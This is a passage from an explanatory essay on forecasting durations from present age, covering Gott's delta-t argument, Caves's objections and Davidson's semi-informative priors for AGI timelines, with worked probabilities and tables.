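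Caves was unimpressed by Gott's intervals because their upper limits are so distant that anyone could have written down something similar without a theory. He focused on the high probabilities that Gott's formula gives to very long lives. His example was the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. A journal's fortunes depend on its editors and readers, so Caves thought a human lifetime, say 60 years, should matter to the forecast. He compared Gott's formula with a constant yearly closure risk of 1 in 60, and with a compromise in which the risk falls as the journal ages, but more slowly than under Gott's.

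| *Nature* lasts at least this long after 1993 | Gott's formula | Compromise | Constant risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 123 years | 50% | 31% | 13% |
| 492 years | 20% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 1,107 years | 10% | 0.2% | 1 in 100 million |

Caves did not claim that either alternative was right. But the three columns give very different long-run forecasts, and all are consistent with a journal that is still publishing today.

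### Once the age is known

Caves's main objection is to the derivation. He accepts Gott's reasoning for someone who comes across a thing in progress without knowing its age, since half of all such things are in the first half of their lives. But a forecast stated as a multiple of the thing's current age is useless to someone who doesn't know that age, and learning it changes the problem.

Suppose a country builds equal numbers of two kinds of wall at a steady pace. One kind stands for exactly 10 years and the other for exactly 40. A visitor who comes upon a wall at a random moment does have a 50% chance of seeing it in the first half of its life. If a plaque gives the wall's age, the chance that it will last at least that long again is as follows:

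| Age on the plaque | Chance of lasting as long again |
| --- | --- |
| Under 5 years | 100% |
| 5 to 10 years | 50% |
| 10 to 20 years | 100% |
| 20 to 40 years | 0% |

The average of these chances, weighted by the number of walls of each age, is 50%. Gott's figure is right for the whole collection of walls, but for a particular wall only if it is between 5 and 10 years old.

Caves concludes that Gott could not treat his visit as a random moment in the Wall's lifetime, because he knew he was there exactly eight years after its construction. From the Wall's age he could learn only that it would last at least eight years in total. He should therefore have taken his prior probabilities for how long such walls last, removed those for lifetimes under eight years and rescaled the rest.

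One of Caves's examples is an extreme case. Kidnappers tell a prisoner that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes after a timer starts, and the prisoner wakes to see that it has run for 20. Exactly ten minutes remain, but Gott's formula gives a 2/3 chance that at least ten remain and a 1/3 chance that at least 40 do.

### A prior without a time scale

The forecast therefore depends on a prior over total durations, as P. Buch pointed out in a letter to *Nature* in 1994. Gott replied with the version of his argument that uses what statisticians call the Jeffreys prior, in which the weight on a total duration L falls as 1/L. This prior contains no time scale, so changing the unit of time leaves it the same. Buch objected that its weights add up to infinity. Gott answered that they add up to a finite total once the age is known, and Caves agreed with him on that point.

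Caves found a different mistake. A random visitor is more likely to find a long-lived thing in progress than a short-lived one. In the country with two kinds of wall, builders put up equal numbers of each, but at any given time four times as many 40-year walls as 10-year walls are standing. Finding a thing in progress therefore multiplies the weight on each total duration L by L. The chance of finding it at exactly its present age is proportional to 1/L, so the two factors cancel. The result is the original prior with durations shorter than the present age removed.

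If the prior over everything that ever begins falls as 1/L, the weights above the present age add up to infinity and there is no forecast. That prior has to fall as 1/L² to give T/(T+s). In his 2008 revision of the paper, Caves shows that a 1/L² prior over everything that ever begins expresses the same ignorance as a 1/L prior over the things in progress when a visitor arrives. A flat prior over hazard rates also produces the 1/L² prior, so Caves's result is the limit of Laplace's rule as its trials become infinitely short.

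Gott's answer uses a problem from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller in an unfamiliar town sees a tram numbered 100 and wonders how many trams the town has. With a 1/n prior on the number of trams, there is an even chance that the town has 200 or more. Caves's extra factor corresponds to the case where the traveller is in their home town, since more people live in large towns than in small ones. Gott agrees that Caves's procedure is correct for someone who knows how town sizes are distributed. For someone who doesn't know even the typical size, he shows that weighting towns by population turns a 1/n prior into another 1/n prior, so the answer stays the same.

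The philosophers Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, side with Gott. They read his prior as a statement about things that exist now, which already allows for long-lived things being easier to come across. They say rationality doesn't require either reading. They also point out that the formula stays consistent over time. A forecaster who waits *a* years without seeing the end and then applies the formula again gets the same result as one who updates the old forecast, because T/(T+a) × (T+a)/(T+a+b) = T/(T+a+b).

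Under these replies, the formula still holds, but observing at a random moment is no longer enough to justify it. Gott writes that he uses the prior because he doesn't know the problem's scale, not because he thinks it has none. He also accepts that data on similar cases give better forecasts. When Gott's paper came out, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and the formula predicted he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. The records of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the two-term limit and the chances of death, resignation and defeat narrowed it further, to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton served 2,795 more days.

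Monton and Kierland go further and doubt that complete ignorance of scale is common in practice. Nobody thinks a geyser could outlast the sun, so even a visitor who knows nothing about geysers should set an upper limit on its lifetime. The formula can still be roughly right below that limit, but it fails above it. Caves similarly concluded in 2008 that people should use the formula only when they can't identify any time scale. He called the two derivations wrong, but not the formula itself.

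### Six old dogs

In late 1999 Caves emailed his physics department in New Mexico to ask about pet dogs, and lodged a notarised list of 24 of them with their dates of birth. Gott's formula gave each dog an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves picked the six dogs that were more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that it would die before reaching twice its age. Under the formula, Gott could expect to gain $3,000, with an 11% chance of losing money overall. He declined, telling Physics World "I don't do bets" (*Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet*, 2000). When Caves checked in 2008, all six dogs had died, and he would have won $6,000.

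Gott replied that his formula applied to a dog picked at random, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs were special by definition. Four months after the forecast date, all 24 were alive and so past their lower limits. Only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, could outlive their upper limits, so he expected the formula to be right for at least 22 dogs.

Gott was probably right about the 24 dogs, and Caves was right about the six. But Gott's defence also rules out some of his own forecasts, because someone had picked the subjects for their age, just as Caves had picked the six dogs. Glanz asked about the White Sox as a long-suffering fan, and in 1996 the Chicago Cubs were the only major-league team that had waited longer for a title. The *Wall Street Journal* asked Gott to forecast the futures of 14 famous things, among them Stonehenge, the Pantheon and the Great Wall of China, which are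 famous partly because they are old.

### When people ask about AI

The delta-t argument therefore works only for someone who knows of no time scale that governs the thing and who asks at a moment unrelated to its age. Gott says not to use it at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland work out when a special moment matters, using a park of geysers much like the one in Astral Codex Ten's essay. If a ranger takes visitors to see a geyser's single burst of purple water, they can still use the formula, since nobody has told them whether the burst comes early or late in an eruption. They can't use it if a tour bus takes them to see an eruption start, because the eruption would be a few minutes old whether it was going to last an hour or a century.

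Questions about the next AI breakthrough often resemble the tour bus example, because people ask them just after a company releases a striking model. Suppose new methods arrived exactly seven years apart, and forecasters asked only at random moments in the first year after each one. The formula's median wait would be under a year, while the true wait would be more than six. About one in six of the 95% intervals would miss, all by ending too soon. If forecasters instead asked only in the last year before each new method, when rumours were circulating, the median wait would be five to seven years too long.

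A forecaster could drop the random moment and rely on the 1/L² prior directly, since a month without a breakthrough is the same evidence whoever asks. But the prior would then have to suit AI. It implies that half of all gaps longer than a month end before they reach two months, which is hard to believe of a field that took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. Forecasters also know roughly how long it takes to raise money, build a data centre and train a model, and Caves says time scales of this kind rule the formula out.

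AGI is different because the count starts in 1956, well before most of the people now asking were born, so they aren't asking because the wait has just begun. They may well be asking because it seems nearly over, and interest in the question has grown with the field. Suppose the number of people asking each year grows in proportion to the field's age. A question picked at random is then more likely to come late in the wait, and the chance of going another s years without AGI becomes (T/(T+s))². This is the Pareto distribution with α = 2, which Ord derived from a hazard rate that rises with time. At the end of 2026 it gives AGI a 13% chance of arriving within five years, against 7% from the plain formula. Caves's objection to moving from an average over all moments to one known age applies here too, and people have also asked at times when AGI only seemed near. So the 13% is mainly evidence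 of how much the forecast depends on who is asking and when.

Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by fixing the date before they know what they will find, as Gott did when he sampled every show running in New York on the day his paper came out. A forecast made every January, regardless of what companies have released, is closer to one made at a random moment than a forecast prompted by a launch.

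Gott himself applied his argument to AI in the 1997 article. Some people, he wrote, might expect computers or genetic engineering to produce new intelligent species with a much longer future than ours. In that case, most observers would live after the discovery, so anyone who expects it should ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" His argument treats the reader as a random pick from all the observers who will ever live, machines included. But only people who live before such machines exist have reason to wonder whether they will come, so everyone who wonders will find that the machines haven't come yet.

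## Davidson's 2021 forecast of AGI, counted in calendar years

Davidson begins with Laplace's rule, which can produce a forecast of AGI from a start date alone. He counts each calendar year after 1956 as one trial, so by the end of 2020 AI researchers had failed 64 times. The chance of 16 more failures, one for each year from 2021 to 2036, is 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

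### Why 20% is too high

Davidson rejects the figure because the rule would have been far too optimistic in 1956. It would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The 64 years without AGI since then lower the estimate a lot, but it started so high that the 2036 figure is still too high. The Jeffreys prior for success rates, another supposedly neutral prior, puts extra weight on rates near 0 and near 1 and has the same fault. It would have given an 82% chance within ten years of 1956, and it now gives about 11% by 2036.

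Davidson also raises the problem that divided the seismologists Ada and Byron, since the ten-year figure depends on the length of a trial:

| Length of a trial | AGI within the first ten years | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 20.0% |

The length of a trial has little effect on the 2036 forecast, because after 64 years of failure the rule is close to its limit for very short trials, which is 16/80. Trial length does distort what the rule implies about the 1950s and 1960s, but the main problem for a forecast of the 2030s is the high probability the rule gives to early success.

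### The four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs that the plain calculation fixes without argument. The regime start-time is the date from which failures count, on the assumption that earlier failures are weak evidence about the chances afterwards. The trial definition sets what counts as one trial, here a calendar year of sustained research. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success the forecaster would have given the first year. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how quickly the forecaster's estimate falls from f as failures accumulate. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior when common sense and reference classes supply these inputs.

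After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = 1/(1/f + n/v)

where p is the unknown yearly chance of success and E(p) is its average over the forecaster's beliefs. As in Carnap's formula, the prior works like extra trials seen before the count began, here v successes in v/f trials. Adding n real failures lowers the share of successes to v/(v/f + n), and dividing top and bottom by v gives the formula. Laplace's rule is the case where v is 1 and f is 1/2, and other values of f with v at 1 give Carnap's c\*.

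When v is 1 and f is 1/N, the chance of success within the first N−1 trials is 50%. A small f also makes the forecast slow to change. Lowering the yearly chance from 1/100 to 1/200 takes 100 failures, but lowering it from 1/200 to 1/400 takes 200.

Davidson's central choice is f = 1/300 and v = 1. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. If 2021 fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and so on. The chance that all 16 years fail is

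363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

or 95.8%, which leaves 4.2% for AGI by 2036.

The 64 years without AGI lower the forecast by only one percentage point, since a forecaster who ignored them and kept the yearly chance at 1/300 would get 5.2%. Almost all of the drop from Laplace's 20% comes from the choice of f. Laplace's rule would give a yearly chance of 1/364 after 362 failures, so setting f to 1/300 has the same effect as keeping Laplace's prior and supposing that AI researchers had been failing since 1658.

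### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson estimates f from four reference classes. He warns that all four arguments are fairly weak and that a reasonable person could reach estimates that differ from his by a factor of three or more.

Davidson puts the most trust in comparing AGI with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He lists 11 such goals that researchers reached, in a median time of 75 years. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his shorter account for the same foundation, gives some examples. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1951 engineers had built a nuclear power plant. In 1900 doctors had only primitive treatments for infections, and by 1962 chemists had found most of the classes of antibiotics in use today.

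Davidson acknowledges that a list of successes can't show how often fields fail. Taken at face value, a median of 75 years would mean f = 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. His conservative estimate instead gives such a field a 25% chance of succeeding within a century, so f = 1/300. His optimistic estimate is 50% within 50 years, or f = 1/50. He thinks a chance below 3% within a century would be hard to defend, which sets a floor of 1/3000. Lowering f from 1/76 to 1/300 allows for failures missing from the list and for AGI being unusually hard, but the size of the reduction isn't based on data.

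Davidson also considers technologies that transform work and society, and counts two such transformations, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two in 10,000 years would give a yearly chance of 1/5000. But he assumes that a transformation is more likely in years with more technological progress, and most progress is recent. For 1957 this gives a chance between 1/130 and 1/40, depending on how one measures progress. AGI can't be more likely than transformative technology in general, so he takes 1/130 as an upper bound on f. Two events are very few for estimating a rate, and he finds the class only somewhat informative.

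The next class checks the method. If scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and each got the same treatment as AGI, the total number of expected successes should be plausible. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 successes within ten years, or fewer than 0.25 on a stricter view, and derives upper bounds on f of 1/100 and 1/300. These bounds follow if each field has already failed for about a century. At f = 1/100, the yearly chance of success would by then be 1/200, so ten technologies over ten years would yield 0.5 expected successes. He considers the class highly relevant in principle but has little confidence in the exact bounds.

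Davidson's remaining class is notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians had been resolving about 1 in 170 each year. This class has the best data, but he trusts it least because proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI.

| Reference class | What it implies for f | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal of a serious scientific field | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4.2% and 12% | Most |
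| Transformative technology | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Some |
| Other technologies fields are trying to build | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Little |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

Davidson's range for f is 1/1000 to 1/100, and his best guess is 1/300, "perhaps higher". The range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. Reviewers suggested other reference classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Averaging over those ambitions would make f much lower, since people have achieved few of them. The method therefore moves the problem of ignorance from the success rate to the choice of reference class, which people can at least debate.

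### What moves the forecast

The next table starts from Davidson's central case, with f = 1/300, a 1956 start and v = 1, and changes one input at a time:

| Change | AGI by 2036 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.2% |
| Start in 2000 | 4.8% |
| Start in 1945 | 4.1% |
| Start in 1650 | 2.3% |
| v = 10 | 5.1% |
| v = 0.5 | 3.6% |
| v = 0.1 | 1.6% |
| f = 1/50 | 12% |
| f = 1/1000 | 1.5% |
| f = 1/3000 | 0.5% |

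The choice among plausible start dates and values of v matters little because it only affects how much the forecaster learns from failure. Someone who began with a 1/300 chance per year would not be surprised by decades of failure, and so learns little from them whichever start date is used. At f = 1/100 the start date matters more, and moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 8.9% to 12%.

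Each start date rests on an argument about when serious attempts became possible. By 1945 engineers were building the first digital computers, and around 2000 computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. The 1650 date refers to the philosophers who began to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. One could even argue that people have always tried to automate their work, and start in 5000 BC. The forecast is then about 0.2% whatever the value of f, but Davidson thinks this is misleading, because a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technological progress than a recent one. When he weights each early year by world population, economic growth or the growth of French income per person, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as between 139 and 220 modern years.

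With those extra failures, even Laplace's f of 1/2 gives a 5% to 7% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson concludes that the record of failure alone can't justify a forecast much below 5%. A sceptic who says 1% must have thought AGI very hard from the start or be relying on evidence about AI itself.

To choose v, Davidson asks how much the yearly chance of success should reasonably fall after years of failure. Suppose f is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With v at 0.1, the yearly chance drops to 1/600, which seems an overreaction to failures that were fairly unsurprising. With v at 10, it drops only to 1/105, and after another 50 failures only to 1/110. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. He credits the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, with connecting v to the reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about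 equally difficult, the forecaster could be confident of f and should choose a high v. AGI has loose links to several classes that differ widely, which favours a low v.

Davidson handles uncertainty about f by spreading weight over several values and updating the weights as well. If 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 started with equal weight in 1956, their weights by 2020 would be 7%, 36% and 56%, because the years without AGI reduce the weight on the highest value most. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

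Davidson uses the example of a button to show why the weights have to change. Someone gives 50% weight to the button having a 50% chance of making a sound on each press, and 50% weight to it never making a sound. If these weights stay fixed, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, and three presses have a 58% chance of producing at least one. But the chance of ever hearing a sound can't exceed 50%, because the person gave a 50% chance to the button never making one.

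### Will it last as long again?

Readers often reduce Laplace's and Gott's rules to the claim that something that has lasted Y years will probably last about another Y. Davidson warns against this shorthand with the example of a month-old building. Nobody would expect it to last only one more month, because most buildings last much longer.

The "as long again" rule works only when something has lasted far longer than first expected, so that the record outweighs the first guess. In the formula, n/v has to be much larger than 1/f. AI research in 2020 doesn't meet this condition if f is 1/300, since 64 is much smaller than 300. Laplace's rule gave a median further wait of 65 years, roughly as long as the 64 years that had passed. Davidson's central inputs gave 363 years, to 2383. In 1956 the same inputs would have put the median at 2255, so 64 years without success made it 128 years later.

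Davidson adds that with v at 0.5, the short version would become "about another 2Y years". That figure is the inverse of the chance of AGI next year, not the median wait. In his simulations, his distributions became Pareto distributions with an exponent equal to v after enough failures. With v at 0.5, the median wait is therefore 3Y years, as in Taleb's random walk.

### Steps, parts and the constant yearly chance

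The reviewers also included the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that make readers search for them. The remark fits Davidson's assumption that AGI has the same unknown chance of success every year, since he leaves his main defence of it to the twelfth appendix.

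Taken literally, the assumption is false. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, yet the formula makes 1957 the most likely year, because AGI can first arrive in a later year only if nobody has built it before then. Davidson discusses the problem at length in his reply to Hájek and Strasser, and offers several answers in his report. The simplest is to start the count later, for example in 1966 if there was no chance of building AGI in the first ten years.

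A better answer is to model AGI as several parts that must all be ready, each with its own independent yearly chance. For a fair comparison, Davidson keeps the chance of success within the first century at 25%, as in his central case. With two parts, each then needs a first-trial probability of 1/100, and the chance that both are ready within n years is (n/(99 + n))². This is 15.4% for the 64 years to 2020 and 20.0% for the 80 years to 2036. Given no AGI by 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 5.4%, compared with 4.2% under the plain formula. With a hundred parts, it is 6.9%. The forecast rises because the model moves probability from the early years, when AGI had almost no chance, to later ones. If the parts must come in sequence, the early chances are even lower, but a model with ten steps overtakes the plain formula after about 50 years.

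These models agree so closely because they leave open how many parts remain, including the possibility that only one does. If the forecaster instead knew that three independent parts were each still incomplete after 64 years of effort, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be 0.8%, even with Laplace's generous prior for each part, compared with 20% for one part. The answer would be the same if researchers had already completed 997 parts out of 1,000, since under independence past successes are no evidence about the remaining parts. Davidson calls independence an aggressive assumption, with good reason, since researchers who had solved 997 problems would probably have learned something that helps with the other three.

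Halpern thought the sequence of breakthroughs deserved more attention, because a forecaster would have to reset the inputs after each one. He also listed outside events that would change the yearly chance of AGI, such as a government hostile to AI research or a country attacking a rival to stop it from building AGI first. Davidson accepted that the report probably omits considerations nobody has thought of. He argued that his inputs mainly determine the result and that another reasonable distribution with the same inputs would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two, though he admitted the argument is not conclusive.

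A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explainer went further and argued that a "first trial" has no clear meaning or sensible probability. The objection is fair for a literal first year, but Davidson does not estimate f from 1957. He chooses f so that the chance of success within 50 or 100 years looks reasonable, and the disagreement is about that chance.

### One number or several

Halpern objected more broadly to using a single probability at all. A coin known to be fair and a coin nobody knows anything about both get a 50% chance of heads, although the two situations are very different. He would keep a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, and choose the action whose worst weighted regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what an action yields and what the best available action would have yielded.

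In an example from Davidson's reply, investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. One of five equally weighted forecasts implies that AGI is near, and the other four imply that it is far away. The average payoff is 3/5 for investing and 1 for not investing, so someone who maximises the average doesn't invest. But the maximum regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so Halpern's rule recommends investing.

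Davidson's overall central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 combines the calendar-year forecast with versions that count trials in researchers or computing power, and puts 10% of the initial weight on AGI being impossible. His low and high estimates are 1% and 18%, so the 8% is of little use to an institution that would act at 18% but not at 1%.

### The Messiah and the philosopher's stone

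A formula that turns ignorance into a yearly chance of AGI might do the same for any fantasy. Davidson considers the Messiah's arrival and the discovery of the philosopher's stone, and replies that the inputs would differ from those for AGI. No serious scientific field is working on either, so f should be lower. The search for the stone began long ago, so the count of failures is much higher. Most experts think AGI is possible, and humans show that general intelligence can exist, whereas a forecaster should give the stone a large initial chance of being impossible. Some events would also give plenty of warning, so a forecaster can rule out a colony on Mars next year without using a prior. For such events, Davidson would forecast the first clear signs instead.

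His answer is right, but it depends mostly on the weight given to impossibility. With f = 1/3000 and 2,000 years of failed alchemy, the formula still gives a 0.3% chance of finding the philosopher's stone within 16 years, only a little below the 0.5% it gives for AGI at the same f. If the forecaster starts out 90% sure that the stone is impossible, the chance falls to 0.02%. The first-trial probability and the long record of failure can't produce a small enough number by themselves, because the formula was designed for goals that people could plausibly reach.

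### The forecast at the end of 2026

If 2026 counts as another year without AGI, there have now been 70 failures. With Davidson's central inputs, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/370, and the chance by 2036 has fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%, mainly because fewer years remain. The chance over the next 16 years, to 2042, is still 4.2%. Davidson expected this kind of drop, and suggested that people who could rule out AGI before 2025 based on the state of the technology should count those years as failures in advance. Doing so cut his overall estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

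The hermit's estimate of the yearly chance of AGI can only fall, because the only possible news is that another year has passed without it. People who follow AI have seen much more. In 2021 Davidson gave writing novels, running companies and conducting scientific research as examples of what AI could not do nearly as well as people, and thought this should lower the forecast for the next few years. At least the research example is now out of date, since AI systems proved long-standing mathematical conjectures in 2026. The *Nature* piece that Ord cites argued in February 2026 that AGI was already here. If that is right, AGI arrived within six years of a forecast that gave it a 1.6% chance of arriving in that time. Laplace's rule, which Davidson dismissed as too optimistic, gave it 8.5%. One case can't show that Laplace's prior is better, but it counts against a low f.

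A commenter on the forum version of Davidson's summary, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, argued that growing interest in AI forecasts implies a shorter wait for AGI. If the number of interested people grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will live within one doubling time of its arrival. At 11% growth a year, Davidson's figure for AI research papers, one doubling takes less than seven years. This is Gott's random-observer argument, and it has the same weakness, since an observer in 1970 with the same growth rate would also have concluded that AGI had an even chance of arriving within seven years.

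Evidence about AI itself changes how much f matters. Suppose the state of the technology convinces a forecaster that AGI will arrive by 2056 but reveals nothing about when within those 30 years. The last column gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for that forecaster:

| First-trial probability | By 2036, as of 2020 | By 2036, as of the end of 2026 | By 2036, if certain by 2056 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
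| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 42% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 39% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 34% |

Without evidence about AI, the largest forecast in the 2026 column is 13 times the smallest. If the forecaster accepts a deadline, the gap shrinks to eight percentage points, and arguments about reference classes hardly matter. The main difficulty is then justifying the deadline, which Davidson's framework can't do. The framework also represents deadlines poorly, because its distributions have long tails. A forecaster in 1956 who wanted 90% confidence in AGI within a century would have had to accept an even chance within the first 11 years. For anyone who does have a deadline, Davidson recommends a different distribution, such as one that spreads the probability evenly over the remaining years, which gives a 33% chance of AGI by 2036.

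## The same forecast counted in researchers and computing power

Davidson's calendar-year forecast treats 1957 and 2019 as one trial each, although far more people worked on AI in 2019. He cites a count of 22,400 people who published AI research that year and supposes that perhaps ten worked on it in 1956. His hermit also learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field uses, so Davidson repeats the forecast with trials that depend on those quantities. He gets a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when each trial is a calendar year, 8% when trials depend on researchers' work and 15% when they depend on computing power.

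### Smaller trials and different trials

Replacing years with months barely changed Laplace's forecast for 2036, because the ratio of future trials to past ones stayed the same. The ratio changes if each year of work by one researcher counts as a trial, because a fast-growing field will carry out far more trials in the next 16 years than in its whole history. Laplace's rule then gives a 71% chance of AGI by 2036, which implies that the field would do about two and a half times as much research in those 16 years as in the previous 64. With the same start date and the same even chance of success on the first trial, the trial units Davidson tried gave chances between 14% and 71%.

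A forecaster who wants to narrow that range has to explain why one quantity should count rather than another. Davidson's explanation comes from economics.

### A 1% rise in researcher-years

Davidson's preferred trial is a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years that the field has ever worked. He derives it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

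A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is above zero, and make new ideas harder to find if it is below zero.

Davidson needs φ to be below 1. If φ were exactly 1, technology's percentage growth rate would be proportional to the number of researchers, so ten times as many researchers would mean ten times the growth rate. Over the twentieth century the number of researchers rose exponentially while the growth rate stayed roughly constant, so Jones concluded that φ must be below 1.

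With φ below 1, the equation can be solved for A. If R is the total of researcher-years so far, then

A = k × R^(1/(1−φ))

where k is a constant. At φ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a 1% rise in R raises A by 2.01%. Other values of φ give other percentages, but for any given φ the percentage is the same every time. Davidson then assumes that each 1% rise in technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that each 1% rise in researcher-years does too, and he never has to work out what φ is.

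The history of research growth supports a φ below 1, but there is less evidence for Davidson's assumption about technology. He defends it by saying that he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will take, and that impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each further 1% of progress. That impression is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of A for AI.

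Using one researcher-year as a trial gives odd results. Suppose the field grows by 11% a year. Each year's work then adds about 11% to everything done before, and after enough failures the formula gives AGI about a 10% chance of arriving the next year, even after a million years of failure. This trial unit also concentrates the forecast in one period. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI has arrived climbs from 10% to 90% in about 42 years, however hard the forecaster expected AGI to be. Davidson thinks a forecaster this uncertain shouldn't be so confident about the period. The trial unit would also fit Jones's equation only if φ were exactly 1.

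Percentage trials work better because a field growing 11% a year completes about ten and a half of them every year, so the chance of success per year declines slowly, as it did with calendar years. If the number of researchers stops growing, each trial takes longer than the last. Davidson considers a case where the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. He finds a 41% chance that there is still no AGI after 1.2 million years of effort, compared with about 0.02% when he counts calendar years.

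### From 4% to 8%

Each new trial unit needs its own first-trial probability, which Davidson derives from his calendar-year figure of 1/300. He picks a value that would reproduce the calendar-year forecast for a field growing at a normal rate. He takes that rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014.

The AI field has grown faster. Davidson's sources suggest rates from 3% to 21% a year, and he uses 11%, the growth rate of peer-reviewed AI papers over two decades. A year at 11% contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year at 4.3%. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as about 159 years at 4.3%, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(300 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

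The increase from 4% to 8% depends on 4.3% being the right figure for normal growth. Davidson chose 1/300 after looking at successes such as nuclear power and antibiotics, and the fields that produced them may well have grown faster than American research as a whole. If the normal rate is 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields, his forecast falls to 5.1%. He accepts that anyone who had already allowed for rapid growth when choosing 1/300 should give more weight to the calendar-year forecast.

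### Counting computing power

Davidson's other trial is a 1% rise in the computing power that went into the largest AI system so far, measured in arithmetic operations. He would have preferred to count all the computing power ever used in AI research, but that total is harder to measure and forecast. Epoch AI points out that this choice assumes bigger training runs are a key driver of AI progress.

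To set the first-trial probability, Davidson compares computing power with research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computing power, in a period when total researcher-years roughly doubled once. Davidson concludes that one doubling of research has the same effect as about five doublings of computing power, and he calls this number X. A lower X gives computing power more weight and raises the forecast.

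| Value of X | AGI by 2036, largest run costs $100 million | AGI by 2036, largest run costs $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 8.1% |

Davidson also tries three methods based on biology. One gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses 10²⁴ operations, an estimate of what a human brain performs in its first 30 years. Another starts counting only at 10²¹ operations, roughly two weeks of a brain's activity, and gives AGI an even chance by 10⁴¹, an estimate for all of animal evolution. The last spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between those two figures. Davidson doesn't literally believe any of these hypotheses, but averaging them with the X = 5 forecast gives 15%. The biological methods also depart from the hermit's ignorance, since the hermit isn't supposed to know how much computation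 AGI might take.

These are his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 for each trial unit:

| Trial unit | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% rise in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% rise in the largest run's computing power | 2% | 15% | 25% |

### Weights on rival trial units

Davidson gives each unit 30% of the initial weight and leaves 10% for AGI being impossible, which produces his overall estimate of 8%. He gets his low estimate of 1% by using a low first-trial probability, giving computing power no weight and assuming a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. He gets his high estimate of 18% by using a high first-trial probability, starting most of the counts later and assuming a $100 billion training run by 2036.

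These weights have to be updated for the years without AGI, because keeping them fixed would lead to contradictions, as it did with the button that might never make a sound. A forecaster might start with equal weight on calendar years and on computing power with X = 1. In 1956 the calendar-year formula would have given an 82% chance of no AGI by 2020, but the computing-power formula only about 24%. The absence of AGI therefore favors the calendar-year formula, and the weight on computing power falls from 50% to 23%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 8.3%, compared with 13% if the weights had stayed equal.

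Updating on the absence of AGI does little to shift the weights among the more cautious formulas. If calendar years and researcher-years start with equal weights, 64 years without AGI move them only to 56% and 44% by 2020. Davidson set the initial weights by intuition, so the updated weights still largely reflect that intuition.

### What happened to computing power

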